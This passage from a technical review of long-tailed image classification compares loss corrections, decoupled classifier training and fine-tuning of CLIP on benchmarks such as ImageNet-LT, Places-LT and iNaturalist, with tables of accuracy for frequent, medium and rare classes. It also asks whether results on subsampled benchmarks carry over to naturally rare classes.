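| Logit adjustment, tuned | 70.19% |
| Margin loss of Cao and colleagues | 70.43% |
| Cortes and colleagues | 71.51% |

Balanced Softmax scored 4.7 points lower than plain cross-entropy because it corrects for a balanced test set, and the test set was not balanced. Tuned logit adjustment did not lose accuracy, probably because cross-validation picked a coefficient close to zero.

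Cortes, Mohri and Zhong returned to balanced error later in 2025 with *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*. According to Zhu and colleagues, the paper places Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment in a broader family of losses and analyses when minimising those losses leads to the lowest error.

### What frequent classes give up

Zhu and colleagues report accuracy separately for frequent, medium and rare classes, again with cutoffs at 100 and 20 training images per class. All the test sets here are balanced.

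| Dataset and method | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT, cross-entropy | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| ImageNet-LT, margin loss | 64.4% | 46.9% | 25.6% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-LT, adjustment after training | 61.4% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet-LT, Balanced Softmax | 62.1% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-LT, tuned $\beta$ | 61.1% | 49.2% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
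| Places-LT, cross-entropy | 38.5% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| Places-LT, margin loss | 36.4% | 16.1% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| Places-LT, adjustment after training | 36.1% | 28.5% | 17.9% | 29.2% |
| Places-LT, Balanced Softmax | 36.7% | 28.4% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Places-LT, tuned $\beta$ | 34.2% | 29.4% | 24.2% | 30.1% |
| iNaturalist, cross-entropy | 75.3% | 66.2% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| iNaturalist, margin loss | 64.1% | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
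| iNaturalist, adjustment after training | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| iNaturalist, Balanced Softmax | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| iNaturalist, tuned $\beta$ | 70.7% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

On ImageNet-LT, Balanced Softmax lowered accuracy on frequent classes by 3.9 points and raised it on rare classes by 20.6. Medium classes account for most of the overall gain because there are 479 of them and only 136 rare ones. The margin loss lowered accuracy on frequent classes by only 1.7 points and reached nearly the same overall accuracy.

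On Places-LT and iNaturalist, however, the margin loss did worse overall than plain cross-entropy. Cao and colleagues had found a gain of more than seven points on iNaturalist, so the margin loss's benefit seems to depend heavily on the training set-up. The adjustments based on class frequency improved overall accuracy on all three datasets.

Raising $\beta$ above 1 usually increases accuracy on rare classes further and reduces it further on frequent ones. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, the tuned $\beta$ raised accuracy on the four rarest classes by 10.5 points and lowered it on the three largest by 5.0. A $\beta$ chosen for balanced accuracy may therefore be a bad choice when most of the data come from frequent classes.

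Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment makes frequent classes lose far more accuracy. Ren and colleagues calculate that the two together favour rare classes roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the combination on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, using its own augmentation method throughout. With logit adjustment alone, accuracy was 62.4% on frequent classes and 26.1% on rare ones. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but cut it to 48.7% on frequent ones, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

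Shifting the logits does little for the rarest classes when the imbalance is extreme. Zhu and colleagues cropped objects from LVIS, a collection of everyday scenes, to make a dataset of 1,203 classes with between one and 50,550 training images each. Accuracy on the rare classes was 0.3% with cross-entropy, 2.4% with Balanced Softmax and 3.3% with a tuned $\beta$. The medium classes had enough images for the correction to work, and Balanced Softmax raised their accuracy from 9.0% to 23.9%.

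## What do separate classifier training and pretrained models change?

Retraining only the last layer of a network can raise its accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT from 8% to about 30%. Fine-tuning a model pretrained on web images and their captions can reach more than 70% on the same classes. Retraining helps because plain training leaves the last layer biased towards frequent classes, even when the features below it carry useful information about rare ones. A pretrained model has better features, but it has probably also seen many pictures of the classes that the benchmark makes rare.

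### Correcting only the last layer

Cao and colleagues delayed applying class weights until late in training because plain training had given them better features. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, separate the two stages completely. They train the whole network for 90 epochs, then freeze every layer except the last and correct only that layer. This is called decoupled training.

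For the first stage, they compared several ways of drawing training images. The probability that the next image comes from class $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of images in the class. With $q=1$, every image is equally likely, so the largest class of ImageNet-LT turns up 256 times as often as the smallest. With $q=\tfrac12$ it turns up 16 times as often, and with $q=0$ all classes are equally likely. Another schedule moves gradually from $q=1$ to $q=0$ during training.

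For the second stage, they tried four corrections:

- Classifier retraining discards the last layer and trains a new one for 10 epochs with balanced sampling ($q=0$).
- Weight normalisation rescales the existing weights without further training.
- Learnable weight scaling keeps the direction of each class's weight vector and learns one scaling factor per class with balanced sampling.
- The nearest-class-mean method replaces the last layer and assigns each image to the class whose average feature vector is closest.

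Weight normalisation exploits a side effect of plain training, which gives frequent classes longer weight vectors. A longer vector produces larger logits, so it wins more of the close decisions. Kang and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its own length:

$$\tilde w_j = \frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert^{\tau}} .$$

Suppose the weight vector of a frequent class has length 2 and that of a rare class has length 1. An image with a feature vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the frequent class and 0.5 with the rare one. The logits are 7 and 5, so the network predicts the frequent class. With $\tau=0.7$, the lengths become $2^{0.3}\approx1.23$ and 1, the logits become 4.3 and 5, and the prediction switches to the rare class.

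These are the accuracies of ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet-LT:

| Training | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Balanced sampling throughout | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradual move to balanced sampling | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Plain, then classifier retraining | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
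| Plain, then weight normalisation | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| Plain, then learnable scaling | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Plain, then nearest class mean | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 47.3% |

Correcting the last layer raised accuracy on rare classes by about 20 points and lowered it on frequent classes by 4 to 9 points. Retraining only the last layer with balanced sampling gave the same accuracy on frequent classes as using balanced sampling throughout training, but 12 points higher accuracy on rare ones. Both methods train the last layer with balanced sampling, so the difference probably comes from the features, which are better when learned with natural sampling.

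In normalisation, the choice of $\tau$ trades accuracy on frequent classes against accuracy on rare ones. On Places-LT, a value of 0.8 gave 37.8% accuracy on frequent classes and 31.8% on rare ones, while 0.6 gave 41.4% and 25.3%. Kang and colleagues chose 0.8 using a balanced validation set and 0.6 using the training set, so someone without rare images to hold out for validation may end up with a weaker correction.

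### Is the damage only in the last layer?

Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features, and one of their experiments seems to support this. They first trained ResNeXt-50 in the ordinary way, then continued training different parts of it with balanced sampling. Overall accuracy was 49.5% when they retrained only the last layer, 48.9% when they also retrained the last block of layers, and 46.3% when they retrained the whole network at the normal learning rate.

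This is evidence that balanced sampling damages features, but it does not show that imbalance leaves them unharmed. Kang and colleagues trained all their models on the same imbalanced images and did not compare the features with those from a balanced dataset. Dablain and colleagues made that comparison on three smaller datasets and found that retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered only 20% to 55% of the accuracy lost to imbalance.

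The results for larger networks also suggest that features matter. With plain training, ResNet-50 reached 5.8% accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, and the much larger ResNeXt-152 reached 10.4%. With weight normalisation, they reached 27.4% and 35.8%. The larger network's features are more useful for rare classes, but with plain training the bias in its last layer hides much of this advantage.

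*Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured feature quality during training on CIFAR-100-LT, using a score that combines how far apart the classes are with how tightly the images of each class cluster. The score for rare classes peaked at epoch 120 and then fell, while the score for frequent classes kept improving. The decline occurred with balanced contrastive learning, which already corrects for class frequency, so a better last layer would not have prevented it.

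Wang, Lassila and Ali (2025), in *Solving the long-tailed distribution problem by exploiting the synergies and balance*, object that the second stage of decoupled training cannot improve the features, because no gradients reach the frozen layers. Kang and colleagues found that letting gradients through did not help with balanced sampling, which repeatedly shows the network the same few rare images. Training all layers seems to work better with a shift in the logits. Chen and colleagues compared ResNeXt-50 models on ImageNet-LT and reported 51.4% accuracy with Balanced Softmax, which shifts the logits and trains all layers at once, and 49.4% with weight normalisation. Accuracy on rare classes was about 30% for both.

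### Expert ensembles, augmentation and flat minima

Several methods try to improve the features as well as the last layer. The table shows results that Chen and colleagues list for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. The training recipes differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Method | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 65.2% | 37.1% | 9.1% | 38.3% |
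| Classifier retraining | 64.0% | 44.8% | 18.1% | 42.3% |
| RIDE, three experts | 68.1% | 49.2% | 23.9% | 48.0% |
| CUDA (augmentation) | 67.3% | 50.4% | 21.4% | 47.6% |
| Balanced contrastive learning | 67.2% | 53.1% | 32.9% | 51.9% |
| The same, with flat minima and weight preservation | 67.3% | 54.9% | 34.9% | 53.2% |

RIDE (2021) averages the predictions of several experts, which are copies of a network's upper layers that share the lower ones. Predictions learned from few images vary a lot between training runs, so this variation is largest for rare classes, and averaging cancels part of it. In the table, RIDE beats plain training by 15 points on rare classes without losing accuracy on frequent ones.

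Sharing layers can introduce error, which Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *OSDTW* for a network with one branch for the frequent half of the classes and another for the rare half. Shared layers learn from the images of both halves, so their weights are less noisy. But if the best weights for the two halves differ, sharing adds an error that grows with the square of the difference. Chu and colleagues estimate both effects from separately trained networks and use the estimates to choose how many layers to share.

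Augmentation creates altered copies of images, for example by cropping or rotating them. CUDA (2023) adjusts the strength of the alterations for each class during training. The CUDA experiments also showed that augmenting a class can harm that class while helping the others, so applying the strongest alterations to rare classes could harm them.

Methods that seek flat minima look for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. A sharp minimum, where small changes raise the loss a lot, tends to generalise worse. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the standard method, minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

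$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\approx\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. Frequent classes dominate $g$, so the method mostly tests whether the minimum is flat for them. Chen and colleagues sort the classes into groups and compute a gradient $g_k$ for each group. They then remove the part that points along the overall gradient:

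$$\hat g_k = g_k - \frac{g_k\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

The method perturbs the weights along $\hat g_k$ instead of $g$. It also penalises changes to weights that earlier gave a group good features.

Adding the flat-minima component to balanced contrastive learning raised overall accuracy from 51.9% to 52.7%, and adding both components raised it to 53.2%. Ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation reached only 52.1%. With plain cross-entropy, the two components raised accuracy on frequent classes from 65.2% to 71.8%, but on rare classes only from 9.1% to 9.7%. Classifiers trained to find flat minima therefore still need a correction for class frequency.

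### Fine-tuning image-text models

CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, can classify images without any training on the dataset, which is called zero-shot classification. It computes a feature vector for each class from a phrase such as "a photo of a school bus", then picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Because this method uses none of the dataset's training images, it is not biased by the dataset's class sizes.

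Fine-tuning the whole model on long-tailed data can remove this advantage. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* introduced LIFT, a lighter method, and *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) revised it and repeated the experiments. Both papers used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, and trained with logit adjustment.

| Part of CLIP trained | ImageNet-LT, frequent (LIFT+) | ImageNet-LT, rare (LIFT) | ImageNet-LT, rare (LIFT+) | Places-LT, rare (LIFT) | Places-LT, rare (LIFT+) |
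| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (zero-shot) | 69.0% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Last layer only | 77.9% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| All weights | 81.3% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Small added modules | 81.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 50.9% | 51.7% |

Training all of CLIP's weights raised accuracy on frequent classes by 12 points but lowered it on rare classes by 15. A lighter method freezes CLIP and trains a new last layer and a small module inside each transformer block, which adds 0.62 million weights on ImageNet-LT. It matched full training on frequent classes and beat zero-shot CLIP on rare ones. The modules' exact design matters little. When Shi and colleagues instead trained a small, arbitrarily chosen share of CLIP's own weights, accuracy on rare classes was still 72.5%.

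The explanation is a form of feature deviation. Full fine-tuning distorts the features of a rare class's few training images, so they no longer follow the same distribution as the features of its test images. Logit adjustment assumes that the two distributions match. If they do not, the network's balanced score for class $y$ is off by

$$\ln\zeta_y(x),\qquad \zeta_y(x)=\frac{P_{\text{train}}(\phi(x)\mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(\phi(x)\mid y)},$$

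where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. Suppose a test image of a rare class lands where the class's training images are only a fifth as dense as its test images. Its score for the correct class is then too low by $\ln 5\approx1.6$, which a shift based on class size cannot repair.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* also contains an experiment that adds the parts of LIFT one by one. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-LT:

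| Training | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New last layer on frozen CLIP, cross-entropy | 82.6% | 56.7% | 13.8% | 60.9% |
| + small modules | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 68.9% |
| + logit adjustment | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| + last layer initialised from class names | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| + average over five crops of each test image | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

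The first row is the strongest evidence that the last layer alone can greatly reduce accuracy on rare classes. Zero-shot CLIP classifies about two-thirds of the rare-class images correctly, but a new last layer trained on the same frozen features with plain cross-entropy gets only 13.8% right.

Starting the last layer from the text vectors of the class names improves accuracy on rare classes more than starting it from the training images. A class name is equally informative whether the class has 5 images or 1,280. In the LIFT+ experiments, accuracy on rare classes was 64.4% with a random start, 69.4% when each class started from the average features of its images, and 73.4% with class names.

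Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *CUE* that LIFT, despite its light fine-tuning, misclassified many CIFAR-100-LT images that zero-shot CLIP had classified correctly, especially in rare classes. It assigned most of these images to related classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving each image a single label trains the network to separate related classes in a way that favours the frequent ones.

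One method gives each training image extra labels: the five other classes that zero-shot CLIP finds most similar to the image, and the classes that a language model lists as related to its label. A separate yes-or-no loss with logit adjustment uses these labels. Accuracy on rare classes rose from 74.3% to 82.0% on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, from 71.5% to 73.0% on ImageNet-LT, and from 50.5% to 52.4% on Places-LT. Replacing CLIP's five classes with random ones removed nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100-LT.

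### The best results and where they come from

The table gives leading results from 2025 and 2026, with rare-class accuracy in brackets where the papers report it. The ResNet-50 and the MAE-pretrained transformer are examples of training without text. MAE pretrains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, without using labels.

| Model and pretraining | Source | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
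| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, none | Chen and colleagues (2026) | 57.9% | not reported | 74.4% |
| ViT-B, MAE | Chu and colleagues (2026) | 62.0% (34.9%) | 42.5% (30.9%) | not reported |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 77.4% (73.0%) | 51.7% (52.4%) | 79.6% (81.7%) |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP, five crops | Shi and colleagues (2025) | 78.3% (73.4%) | 52.1% (51.7%) | 80.5% (82.3%) |
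| ViT-L/14, CLIP, five crops | Shi and colleagues (2025) | 83.1% (79.4%) | 53.7% (54.0%) | 84.9% (86.5%) |

With the larger ViT-L/14 and higher-resolution images, Shi and colleagues reached 87.3% on iNaturalist. Model size matters more than recent changes in method. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 gained 4.8 points on ImageNet-LT, while the extra labels Zhang and colleagues used gained 0.4 points over LIFT.

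Researchers still publish results without CLIP. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) trains ResNeXt-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT, but on Places-LT it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as Kang and colleagues did. So many Places-LT results listed as training from scratch include some pretraining.

Four combinations of pretraining and method, all with a ViT-B, give a rough idea of how much each factor contributes. The MAE figures are from Chu and colleagues and the CLIP figures are from Shi and colleagues.

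| Dataset | Pretraining | All classes, plain loss | All classes, long-tail method | Rare classes, plain loss | Rare classes, long-tail method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT | MAE | 54.5% | 62.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | CLIP | 72.1% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 73.4% |
| Places-LT | MAE | 30.3% | 42.5% | 8.7% | 30.9% |
| Places-LT | CLIP | 41.8% | 52.1% | 24.8% | 51.7% |

On ImageNet-LT, replacing MAE with CLIP raises overall accuracy by 16 to 18 points, and the long-tail method raises it by 6 to 8, so about 70% of the total gain comes from pretraining. On Places-LT, the two contribute about equally. The method matters more for rare classes. With CLIP on ImageNet-LT, changing the loss from cross-entropy to logit adjustment raises rare-class accuracy by 30 points.

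The split is approximate because the training recipes differ and the CLIP runs with the plain loss already include the small modules and the start from class names. Comparing networks of similar size gives similar results. A ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP reaches 57.6% on ImageNet-LT without any training on the dataset, almost the same as the 57.9% that Chen and colleagues reached by training a ResNet-50 from scratch with their method. Light fine-tuning raises the CLIP network to 65.9%.

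Pretraining matters less on iNaturalist. LiVT, a 2023 method that trains a ViT-B without CLIP, reaches 76.1%, compared with 80.5% for the fine-tuned CLIP model of the same size. With plain cross-entropy, the CLIP model reaches only 74.7%. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) calculate LIFT's relative improvement in accuracy over the best earlier method trained without a foundation model as 26% on ImageNet-LT, 25% on Places-LT and 4% on iNaturalist.

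### Were the rare classes common in pretraining?

ImageNet-LT and Places-LT make classes rare by discarding images, which does nothing to the number of such images on the web. A class with five training images may have appeared thousands of times in CLIP's pretraining data. None of these studies counts the pretraining images of each class, but zero-shot accuracy gives indirect evidence. These are the results of Shi and colleagues for ViT-L/14:

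| Dataset | Zero-shot, frequent | Zero-shot, medium | Zero-shot, rare | Fine-tuned, rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT | 74.6% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| Places-LT | 38.1% | 39.2% | 45.1% | 54.0% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 11.1% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 86.5% |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP recognises the rare classes in ImageNet-LT almost as well as the frequent ones, and in Places-LT it recognises the rare classes better. CLIP therefore probably learned these rare classes in pretraining, so a high score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it can learn a new class from a few images.

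Overlap is even clearer for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. Shi and colleagues leave out ImageNet-LT results for such a model because the classes overlap. On CIFAR-100-LT, where several classes also overlap, the model reaches 89.7% at an imbalance ratio of 100, compared with 83.4% for the CLIP model of the same size.

iNaturalist is a better test, because its class sizes reflect how often people photograph each species. CLIP does about twice as well on the frequent species as on the rare ones, so species that are rare in the dataset were probably rare in pretraining too. But low zero-shot accuracy can also mean that CLIP does not connect a species' name with its appearance. The jump from 4.9% to 86.5% after 15 epochs suggests that its features could already separate many species it could not name. Pretraining can thus help with unfamiliar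 classes, although the gain over training without CLIP is much smaller than on ImageNet-LT.

The gain can vanish when the images are unlike the pretraining data. Chen and Su compared a fine-tuned CLIP model with a small ResNet-18 trained from scratch, using three medical datasets and logit adjustment for both models. The table shows the average accuracy over classes.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 from scratch | Fine-tuned CLIP |
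| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 24.6% | 20.8% |

On the chest X-rays, the pretrained model did worse than the small network. Its accuracy on the rare classes was 0% with cross-entropy and 11.3% with logit adjustment. A classifier that used features from CLIP's second-to-last layer instead of its last reached 14.2%, perhaps because the last layer is more specialised to web images and captions.

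## Do results on subsampled benchmarks carry over to naturally rare classes?

Classifiers also do worse on classes with few examples in natural data, but the size of the gap and the ranking of methods for closing it carry over less reliably. Subsampling shrinks the whole dataset as well as unbalancing it, and researchers usually shrink the same classes every time. It also leaves the rare classes labelled about as well as the others, whereas naturally rare classes are often labelled worse.

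### Less data or less balance?

CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 has 12,406 images, about a quarter of CIFAR-10, so a network trained on it would make more mistakes than one trained on all of CIFAR-10 even if the ten classes were equally common. A balanced dataset of the same size, with about 1,240 images per class, controls for this.

A rough calculation suggests that having fewer images overall explains less than a third of the extra error on CIFAR-10-LT. Cui and colleagues measured an error of 6.6% on the full dataset and 29.6% on CIFAR-10-LT. If the error of a classifier trained on balanced data falls like $1/\sqrt n$, a classifier trained on a quarter of the images would have twice the error, or about 13%. About 7 of the 23 extra points would then come from having less data and 16 from the imbalance.

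Researchers who compared datasets of the same size also found that imbalance itself is harmful. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compares networks trained on balanced and imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of images. In every configuration, imbalance reduced accuracy more for supervised training than for self-supervised training, which learns features without labels.

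Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the imbalance ratios of the training and test sets. The best training ratio was close to the test ratio. They also kept 200 rare-class images from CIFAR-100 and added more and more images of frequent classes. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose until the training set was nearly balanced, then fell.

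Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features of small subsets of CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and GTSRB, a naturally imbalanced collection of traffic-sign photographs. A random subset keeps the imbalance of its source, while a class-balanced one has as close to equal numbers from each class as possible.

| Training subset | CIFAR-10-LT, 200 images | CIFAR-10-LT, 400 images | CIFAR-100-LT, 200 images | CIFAR-100-LT, 400 images | Traffic signs, 200 images | Traffic signs, 400 images |
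| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 69.6% | 71.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 42.0% | 50.3% |
| Class-balanced | 90.6% | 91.3% | 43.7% | 54.2% | 49.8% | 61.5% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT was 19 points higher with 200 balanced images than with 400 random ones. Since the features were frozen, this is evidence only about the last layer.

Buda and colleagues point to over-sampling as further evidence, because it balances the classes without adding new images. It improved on plain training in nearly all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments but did not match a network trained on the full dataset, so the shortage of images matters as well as the imbalance.

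A rare class has few images and is also outnumbered, and a same-size control doesn't separate the effects of these two disadvantages. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, separated them using bird photographs from the birdwatching site eBird. They took 1,000 species with 10 training images each, then raised the number of images for 10 of the species in steps up to 10,000. Accuracy on the other 990 species hardly changed. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that rare CIFAR-10 classes did worse when frequent classes outnumbered them a thousandfold. The bird species competed mostly with other rare species, and the bird network was pretrained on ImageNet. Either might explain the difference.

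### The same fifty trucks

In the standard CIFAR recipe, as Xu and colleagues describe it, each class keeps its first images in dataset order, so every study that follows the recipe trains on the same 50 trucks and 83 ships. Other papers, such as *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods* (2020), describe removing images at random. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) reuses the version from earlier papers to keep the comparison fair. Reusing one version makes methods easier to compare, but repeating the training with new random seeds then measures only the variation from training and misses the variation from which images were kept.

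Luck in which examples are drawn matters most for small classes. Suppose 5% of trucks are fire engines. A random draw of 50 trucks has no fire engine 8% of the time, and a draw of 25 has none 28% of the time. Xu and colleagues drew random sets of 200 images from CIFAR-10-LT, with less than one truck per set on average, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across five draws. On CIFAR-100-LT it was 0.9 points, probably because luck averages out over 100 classes. The full CIFAR-10-LT has enough trucks to reduce this variation, but each class still makes up a tenth of balanced accuracy.

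Buda and colleagues measured how much results on ImageNet vary with the subsample by choosing the rare classes and their images at random three times, with 900 rare classes and an imbalance ratio of 100. The area under the ROC curve was 90.7, 90.5 and 90.1 with plain training, and 88.4, 84.1 and 83.7 with under-sampling. They warn that differences of one or two points between methods could be due to chance.

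The fixed order also makes the same classes rarest every time. In CIFAR-10-LT they are horses, ships and trucks, and in CIFAR-100-LT they are willow trees, wolves, women and worms. Shuffling the order between runs, as Maini and colleagues did with their subclasses, would show how much a method's gain depends on the order.

### Tuning with images that nobody has

Benchmarks often provide a balanced set of images for tuning. *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods* sets aside ten training images per class, twice as many as the rarest CIFAR-100-LT class has for training at an imbalance ratio of 100. Places-LT has 20 validation images for every class, including those with five training images. A doctor with only 25 images of a rare disease would have to take tuning images from those 25, and holding out ten would leave 15 for training.

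Xu and colleagues show how tuning on a subsampled dataset can mislead. Their method looks for subsets that are varied as well as balanced. They chose its settings on CIFAR-100-LT and kept them for the other datasets. The method scored about one point below simple class-balanced subsets on both CIFAR datasets, but five points below on the traffic-sign dataset.

### The shape of a natural long tail

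The usual test on naturally rare classes is iNaturalist 2018, whose 8,142 species have between 2 and 1,000 training photographs each. ImageNet-LT is an artificial imitation of such data, made by drawing class sizes from a Pareto distribution with a power of 6 and then drawing that many images for each class from the ordinary ImageNet, 115,800 in total. The size of a class in ImageNet-LT is therefore unrelated to how common or recognisable the object is.

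Perrett, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Use Your Head*, argue that the imbalance ratio alone describes imbalanced datasets poorly. They add two measures: the share of classes that together hold half of the training examples, and the share of classes with 20 examples or fewer. Their table includes EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a naturally collected set of cooking videos.

| Dataset | Origin | Imbalance ratio | Classes holding half the data | Classes with 20 examples or fewer |
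| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist 2018 | natural | 500 | 7% | 40% |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 (verbs) | natural | 14,848 | 3% | 19% |
| ImageNet-LT | subsampled | 256 | 16% | 14% |
| Places-LT | subsampled | 996 | 8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | subsampled | 100 | 15% | 30% |

To test whether these shares matter, they made four training sets from a video dataset of hand actions, each with 50,400 videos and an imbalance ratio of 500. As the tail grew longer, accuracy on rare classes and overall accuracy fell by up to 9%, while accuracy on frequent classes rose. Two benchmarks with the same size and imbalance ratio can therefore differ in difficulty by more than most methods improve accuracy.

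### What else is different about naturally rare classes

Natural classes are often finer-grained than the classes in subsampled benchmarks. Two species, for example, may differ only in the shape of a leaf. Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that this matters, since raising the image size from 224 to 320 pixels lowered their 50-layer network's error by 3.0 points on iNaturalist 2018 but by only 0.7 on the full ImageNet. Class weights do not address a lack of detail in the images, which is a separate problem from having too few of them.

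In their headline result on natural data, class-balanced focal loss lowered the error on iNaturalist 2018 by 4 points. It also lowered the error on the full ImageNet by 1.2 points, from 23.92% to 22.71%, although the largest ImageNet class has only 1.78 times as many images as the smallest and the class weights differ by at most 40%. Most of the ImageNet gain therefore probably comes from features of the loss other than the class weights, and some of the iNaturalist gain may too.

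A natural class may also have fewer distinct examples than images. The traffic-sign photographs come in series of nearly identical frames of the same physical sign, so 20 images may show only a few signs. This may be why class-balanced subsets gained only 8 to 11 points on the traffic signs, compared with 17 to 21 on the CIFAR datasets. The traffic signs also have a much lower imbalance ratio, about 10, so there is less imbalance to correct. Van Horn and Perona guarded against a related problem by never putting one photographer's pictures of a species in both the training and test sets.

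Naturally rare classes can also have worse labels. In the emergency-braking data of Hao and colleagues, about one in five of the rare events had the wrong label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, found that mislabelling 10% of the examples in naturally imbalanced tabular datasets hurt performance about as much as raising the imbalance ratio by 500%.

### What equal tuning changes

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues carefully tuned the baseline, which many papers leave untuned when they compare it with a new method. They trained every method with small batches, strong augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly less than 100% confidence) and a running average of the weights. The CIFAR results are for an imbalance ratio of 100. The other three datasets are real collections of skin lesions, eye photographs and satellite images.

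| Training | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Skin lesions | Eye photographs | Satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, tuned | 84.9 | 47.7 | 95.1 | 89.1 | 99.0 |
| Re-weighting | 81.8 | 42.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 98.4 |
| Re-sampling | 82.1 | 42.8 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 47.1 | 95.0 | 89.2 | 98.9 |
| Margin loss, deferred weights | 84.9 | 47.2 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 99.0 |
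| MiSLAS (two-stage training) | 85.1 | 47.3 | 95.4 | 89.4 | 99.2 |
| Their full method | 85.9 | 48.0 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 99.3 |

On the CIFAR datasets, no earlier method beat tuned plain training by more than 0.2 points. Tuned plain training also scored 8 points higher on CIFAR-100-LT than Yuan's plain network, though it used a much larger network. Plain training still reached only 20.1% on the rare classes of CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 70.5% on the frequent ones, and the best combination of methods raised the rare-class figure only to 23.9%.

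The comparison is weak evidence that special methods are unnecessary, because it leaves out Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment, which gave some of the most consistent gains in other studies. Nearly every method also did worse on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50 than at 100, which is odd because the milder imbalance should be easier.

One component of the full method is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that should use a larger step $\rho$ for rare classes. The printed formula instead gives larger steps to more common classes: $\rho_i=\rho/(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the class's share of the data. On CIFAR-10-LT, the largest class's step is about 1.7 times as long as the smallest class's.

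Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then checked whether the methods that do well on CIFAR-10-LT also do well on the real datasets. The correlations were 0.19 for skin lesions, 0.11 for eye photographs and 0.03 for satellite images. The methods' scores on each real dataset are within two points of each other, so noise alone could produce low correlations. The satellite dataset is also a poor test of imbalance, because its ten classes have between 2,000 and 3,000 images each.

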